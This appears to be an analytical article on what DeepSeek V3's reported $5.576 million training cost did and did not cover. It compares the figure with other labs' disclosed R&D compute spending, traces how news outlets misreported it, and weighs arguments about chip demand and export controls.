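The largest figures in the debate cover all the hardware DeepSeek had and the cost of running it. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They based these numbers on SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, and in their article they do not show the calculation or say how many years the operating cost covers.

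Even if the estimates are right, they are not the cost of V3, because DeepSeek shared the GPUs with its parent, High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. V3's training used 2,048 GPUs, about 4% of the total, for less than two months.

The estimates do indicate how much computing time DeepSeek may have had for experiments. Ten thousand H800s provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, more than 30 times what V3's final run used. Other estimates of DeepSeek's hardware were lower. Interconnects cites a range equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, an older and slower chip.

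More recent reports on DeepSeek's finances offer a partial check. In 2025, the company spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million) to rent servers and buy chips and other computing equipment, according to 张's August 2026 Chinese-language article *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. It lost 935 million yuan that year. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* implies 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan, so the company's costs were roughly 980 million yuan ($145 million).

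That is well below the $500 million or so that Interconnects suggested for a year of operations, but about 26 times the cost of V3's final run. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, the 2025 figures come from unnamed people familiar with the company's finances, and High-Flyer may have paid for some of the hardware. In the first seven months of 2026, spending on computing rose to 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), so current budgets are a poor guide to what V3 cost.

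DeepSeek's accounts may eventually clarify some of these costs. The company completed a $15 billion funding round in October 2026 ahead of a possible listing in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). But a prospectus would probably cover only the most recent years and might not separate spending by model.

### How much other labs spend on final runs

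Other AI companies have published better evidence on how final runs compare with total development cost. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of the models each company had released, and adds an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table divides V3's $5.576 million by the final runs' share of each company's R&D compute spending.

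| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs | V3's implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $58 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $45 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $25 million |

The spending figures for the two Chinese companies are fairly reliable. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, so its rental bills cover all its computing and are directly comparable with DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Z.ai's figure includes only computing bought from outside suppliers, so its true total may be higher.

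The cost of the final runs is less certain. Denain and Wu had to estimate it from the arithmetic each model needed, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and a wide range of chip efficiency. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models.

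DeepSeek's ratio may not have matched that of any of these companies. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can copy ideas that already work and spend less on experiments, so final runs would make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not. DeepSeek was behind the leading American labs in late 2024, but it also developed its own attention design, balancing method and FP8 training, all of which needed testing. A share between Z.ai's and MiniMax's seems a sensible guess, and would put DeepSeek's total computing cost at about $25 million to $45 million. Interconnects' estimate that experiments cost two to four times as much as the run gives an overlapping range of $17 million to $28 million.

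Salaries add to the cost of computing. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of the companies' accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of that year. Staff therefore added 34% to 39% to the cost of research computing, although some of those employees worked in sales and administration. If staff added a similar percentage at DeepSeek, developing V3 would have cost roughly $33 million to $63 million, or six to eleven times the reported figure. This estimate assumes that V3's share of DeepSeek's research was proportional to the cost of its final run, and DeepSeek has published no data that could test that assumption.

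## How the figure was reported and what was argued from it

DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure in V3's technical report on 26 December 2024, a month before the figure became famous. Specialists noticed it at once. The programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called it by far the most interesting detail and concluded that a lab could now train a model near the 2024 frontier for less than $6 million. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that V3 looked stronger than Llama 3.1 405B but used about an eleventh of the GPU-hours. Neither mentioned the research that DeepSeek had excluded from the figure, but the omission did little harm because both were comparing one training run with another.

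Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects essay soon afterwards, was warier, warning that the cost of the final training run was a poor guide to what frontier models cost. He wrote that the numbers in circulation were "not yet true". Although Lambert is a specialist and was writing about this problem, he seems to have overlooked DeepSeek's caveat at first. After a reader pointed to it, he added it in full and explained that he had mostly meant the public reaction.

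### The fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released a free chatbot app based on V3 on 10 January 2025 and its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January (Cade Metz, *What to Know About DeepSeek and How It Is Upending A.I.*). A week later the app was at the top of Apple's US download chart. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in value, a stock market record (Rai and Purnell, *What is China's DeepSeek*, Bloomberg, 2025). Shares in ASML, which makes chip-making machines, also fell sharply. Shares in Meta, a large buyer of AI chips, recovered during the day and closed higher.

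That pattern fits a belief that AI would need fewer chips, which would hurt sellers and help buyers. It doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the $5.6 million figure. The figure had been public for a month, and in the week before the fall investors also learned that a Chinese model could rival OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price to users. CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* describes a week in which many people in the industry and on Wall Street focused on "a single number: $6 million", so people were at least using the figure as shorthand for the rest of the news.

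### What the news reports said

*How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley giants* (2025), a New York Times article from 24 January carried by The Star, was the earliest of the major reports. It correctly linked the figure to V3 and described it as the cost of the "raw computing power" that engineers needed to build the system, but it did not mention that earlier research was an additional cost.

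Three days later, most coverage was about R1. In *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup that shook the tech world?*, David Goldman wrote for CNN that DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million "powering its base AI model", which suggests the money went on electricity. He also wrote that the company hadn't said what its model cost to train and had left out research and development. DeepSeek had in fact disclosed a training cost for V3 but not for R1, and the article doesn't distinguish between the two models.

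Greg McKenna's Fortune article of 27 January 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who had read the V3 report and repeated its list of excluded costs. But both McKenna and Baker gave the $6 million as the cost of R1 rather than V3.

News reports, including two from Reuters, differed on what the money had paid for. Reuters wrote in *China's DeepSeek sows doubts on Big Tech's billion-dollar AI spending*, carried by DealStreetAsia, that the company had spent under $6 million to "build" a model. Its report in Interaksyon, *What is DeepSeek and why is it disrupting the AI sector?* (2025), said that "the training of DeepSeek-V3" had required less than $6 million worth of computing power, which is about as accurate as a description of that length can be. Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek’s AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in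 the U.S* reported that DeepSeek said it had spent the sum to make R1.

| Report | Date (2025) | Model given the figure | Verb or phrase | Exclusion stated with the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Star (New York Times) | 24 January | V3 | "build" | No |
| Goldman (CNN) | 27 January | V3, as R1's "base" model | "powering" | Partly, and confusingly |
| McKenna (Fortune) | 27 January | R1 | "made" | Yes, through Baker |
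| DealStreetAsia (Reuters) | Week of 27 January | Not named with the figure | "build" | No |
| Scientific American | By 28 January | R1 | "made" | No |
| Interaksyon (Reuters) | 29 January | V3 | "training" | No |
| CNBC | About 31 January | DeepSeek's "newest" model | "training costs" | Yes, quoted |

The verb used to report the figure matters because "train" can mean a single run, while "build", "make" and "develop" suggest all the work that led to the model. A reader told that DeepSeek built a model for $6 million has no reason to suspect that the figure excludes experiments and salaries.

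The academic survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Sharma, Tuli and Badam, 2025), which compares GPT-4o with DeepSeek's models, also put V3's "full training" at $5.6 million to $6 million without mentioning what the figure excluded. It applied the figure to V3-0324, a March 2025 update, although the figure dates from December 2024 and can't include the update's extra training. It also gave about $100 million as the cost of GPT-4o in one passage and of GPT-4 in another, though these are different models released 14 months apart.

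The most persistent mistake was attributing V3's cost to R1. The BBC's *DeepSeek: The Chinese AI app that has the world talking* made it, and The Japan Times (2025) was still making it in July. The error was small in dollars, since R1's own training would add only about 5% to V3's cost, but it confused people about what the money had paid for. An AI executive quoted by Scientific American suggested that the $6 million might cover only fine-tuning of an existing model, when it was the cost of training the underlying model from scratch.

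Some comparisons distorted the scale far more than others. Goldman set the $5.6 million against the hundreds of millions or billions that US companies "spend on their AI technologies", and later mentioned Meta's plan to spend at least $65 billion in a year. Those sums pay for data centres, research and services for customers, as well as many training runs. The New York Times made a much fairer comparison when it reported that Meta had spent about ten times as much on its latest model. At DeepSeek's assumed price, Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours come to $62 million, 11 times V3's total.

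### Accusing DeepSeek of hiding what it had disclosed

By the end of January, some reports were wrongly criticizing DeepSeek for exclusions it had disclosed. Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because DeepSeek had not included research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That list is almost word for word the one in DeepSeek's own caveat. The criticism was fair to people who had repeated the figure without the caveat, but not to DeepSeek.

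SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers then gave critics a much larger number to cite. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* presented it as evidence against the claim that DeepSeek had trained models far more cheaply than its rivals. The article did explain that the $6 million covered only GPU time. But the $1.6 billion was for servers used for trading, research and customer service as well as training, so it is a poor measure of what one run cost. A reader pointed out in the comments that the GPUs could still be used after the model was built.

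TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* put "training costs" in the billions and said DeepSeek had spent much more to train R1 than it had claimed. SemiAnalysis had estimated the cost of the company's whole fleet, not the cost of training R1.

The accusation was still circulating in June 2026, when The Monexus' *The $6 Million Lie* called the figure "almost entirely fiction" and put the true spending above $2 billion. The article also treated DeepSeek's supposed failure to disclose R1's cost as revealing, although DeepSeek had published it nine months earlier. The Monexus is a minor outlet and its article is not evidence about costs, but it shows how long the error lasted.

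A short report on the German site heise got all of this right. Its writer attributed the figure to V3, explained that the GPU rent was hypothetical, and quoted the paper's statement of what the figure excluded before turning to SemiAnalysis's estimates.

### The same mistakes with R1's $294,000

When DeepSeek published R1's cost in September 2025, several outlets repeated January's errors with a smaller number. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reported that training the model took $294,000 and 512 chips. Leaving out V3 was much more misleading than mixing up the two models had been in January, because it made R1 appear to cost one-twentieth as much as the two runs together.

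In an article carried by CTV News, Reuters compared R1's $294,000 training cost with a remark by OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. V3 is R1's foundation model, so the comparison left out the DeepSeek spending that corresponded to Altman's figure. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that V3's cost was extra and that estimates of it ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, but did not give the published figure of $5.576 million.

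ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* says the new figure appears to have "completely shot down" Dario Amodei's 2024 prediction that building a model could one day cost $100 billion. But the new figure is the price of adding reasoning to an existing model, so it can't refute a prediction about what companies would pay for the most capable models.

### Cheap models, chip budgets and export controls

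Many people concluded from the January reports that if a small company could match the leaders for a few million dollars, the leaders were wasting money on chips, and keeping chips from China would achieve little. Chris Nicholson, a venture capitalist quoted in The Star, said that far more companies have $6 million to spend than have $100 million or $1 billion. Rai and Purnell wrote that DeepSeek's efficiency called into question both the vast spending on Nvidia's best chips and the US export curbs meant to prevent such a breakthrough.

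In his essay, Amodei argued that companies put any savings from cheaper training into training better models, because more capable models are so valuable. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". The argument that companies will buy fewer chips once training gets cheaper assumes that they want a fixed level of ability.

Spending since then supports him. Alphabet announced plans for $75 billion of capital spending in 2025 about a week after the crash, and renting an H100 costs more now than when DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek reportedly spent about nine times as much on computing in the first seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Much of that may have gone to serving customers, but efficiency didn't remove the company's need for chips.

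The $5.6 million is weak evidence about export controls as well. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the run shows what a good team could do with chips the first controls allowed. Amodei argued that the controls could never have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that their purpose was to stop China from getting the millions he expected the most advanced systems to need in 2026 or 2027. Rai and Purnell reported that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, had told a Chinese interviewer the company was limited by access to the best chips, not by money.

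A better argument against the controls doesn't depend on the dollar figure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist quoted in The Star, said that the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek's engineers to train more efficiently. V3's routing, designed around the H800's slow links, is an example. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He was openly campaigning for tighter controls at the time, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so his essay is advocacy as well as analysis.

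### The final-run objection

The most common reply to the cheap-AI argument was that the final training run is only a small part of a model's cost. Baker wrote that a lab could train a model as good as R1 with a $6 million run if it had already spent "hundreds of millions of dollars on prior research" and had much larger clusters. Bloomberg reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the same point in Paris in February (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million to a single item on a product's bill of materials. The policy analyst Gregory Allen, interviewed by Michigan Public (2025), compared the missing costs to the cost of developing a new drug.

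They were right about what the figure measures. A start-up with $6 million and no earlier work could not have produced V3. Baker's amount, hundreds of millions of dollars, is doubtful, though, because he gave no calculation and disclosures by similar Chinese companies suggest tens of millions. A total as high as his probably has to include hardware and research that also served other models.

Baker and Hassabis also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, training a model on a rival's outputs. If they were right, DeepSeek would have benefited from some of the rival's spending without paying for it. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They accepted that V3's web data would have included some AI-generated text. Neither Baker nor Hassabis gave evidence of how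 much any such help was worth.

### Was V3 cheaper than expected?

Amodei had a separate argument that would hold even if nobody counted the earlier research. He took the $6 million at face value and asked whether a run at that price was surprising. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", he wrote, and he guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Patel and colleagues cite the same rate. The expected saving after a number of months is then

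saving = 4^(months ÷ 12)

Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months before his essay, and that at the ordinary rate of progress a model of equal quality would by then be about three to four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of two on the same cost curve, so the trend would make it up to eight times cheaper. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, so V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted only if Sonnet cost more than that.

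The result depends heavily on the adjustments for time and quality. By Amodei's own dates, the two training runs were 7 to 10 months apart, over which the trend would cut costs by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling that for quality puts V3 exactly on trend if Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million, and "a few" tens of millions could be above or below that range. The factor of two is Amodei's judgement. He thought it generous to V3, especially given Sonnet's strength in real-world coding, but Willison took DeepSeek's benchmarks to show that the two models were about equal. If they were equal, V3 was cheaper than the trend implies as long as Sonnet cost more than about $18 million.

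GPT-4 provides a rough check. OpenAI released it 21 months before V3, and if costs fall fourfold a year, a model that cost $100 million then should have cost about $9 million by V3's release. V3 cost less than that and was better than the original GPT-4. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 some months before releasing it, so the predicted cost should be lower than $9 million. V3 therefore looks somewhere between on trend and moderately ahead of it. Patel and colleagues, who otherwise dismissed the $6 million figure, accepted that DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and ability.

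Hassabis also denied that DeepSeek was an outlier in efficiency and said Google's Gemini models gave better performance for their training cost. He runs a competing lab and offered no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim.

### Comparing one final run with another

The objection that the figure covers only the final training run applies to DeepSeek's rivals too. The Star's *How did DeepSeek build its AI with less money?* (2025), a New York Times explainer from February, says the figure excludes research and adds that "the same is true of any cutting-edge AI project". Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Counting the cost of experiments for V3 but not for GPT-4 would be as unfair as comparing V3's final run with Meta's whole budget.

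| Model | Cost of training | Compared with V3 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20 million to $40 million | 4 to 7 times | Amodei's "a few $10M's", read as two to four |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $62 million | 11 times | Meta's GPU-hours at $2 |
| GPT-4 | More than $100 million | At least 18 times | Altman's remark |

Only the Llama row is based on published GPU-hours. Amodei contrasted the cost of training one model with a company's whole research budget, so his Sonnet figure is probably for training alone. Altman's GPT-4 figure may include more than the final run, which would shrink the gap between GPT-4 and V3. The gap with Sonnet and Llama would remain, and Amodei conceded that V3 had cost "a good deal less" than comparable US models.

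A cheap final run is also useful to labs that didn't pay for the research behind it, because DeepSeek published its methods and a lab that knows which ideas work can skip many of the failed experiments. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher quoted in the same explainer, said innovation is rare because people fear losing millions on something that fails. In the Interconnects essay, Lambert expected the open reports to make others more willing to spend on large models, since the risk of failure falls as knowledge spreads.

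The saving is limited because DeepSeek did not release V3's training data or its full training code. Another lab copying the model would have to rebuild both and hire people with rare skills. Lambert therefore thought other labs were still a few years away from training a model of V3's quality for about $5.5 million.

Evidence from 2025 is strongest for R1's methods. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, told *Scientific American* that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the *Nature* paper on R1, said that other labs' replication attempts suggested the training method worked without OpenAI's data. These labs could start from models that others had trained and released for free. In January 2025, students at Berkeley had similarly spent $450 on computing to build a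 reasoning model, Sky-T1, from Alibaba's free models.

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million to train at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour, and Lambert had written that his Olmo team was taking direct inspiration from DeepSeek's techniques. But Olmo 3 is a much smaller model with an ordinary dense architecture, so its low cost shows that a non-profit lab can afford a serious training run, not that it could reproduce V3 for the price DeepSeek reported.
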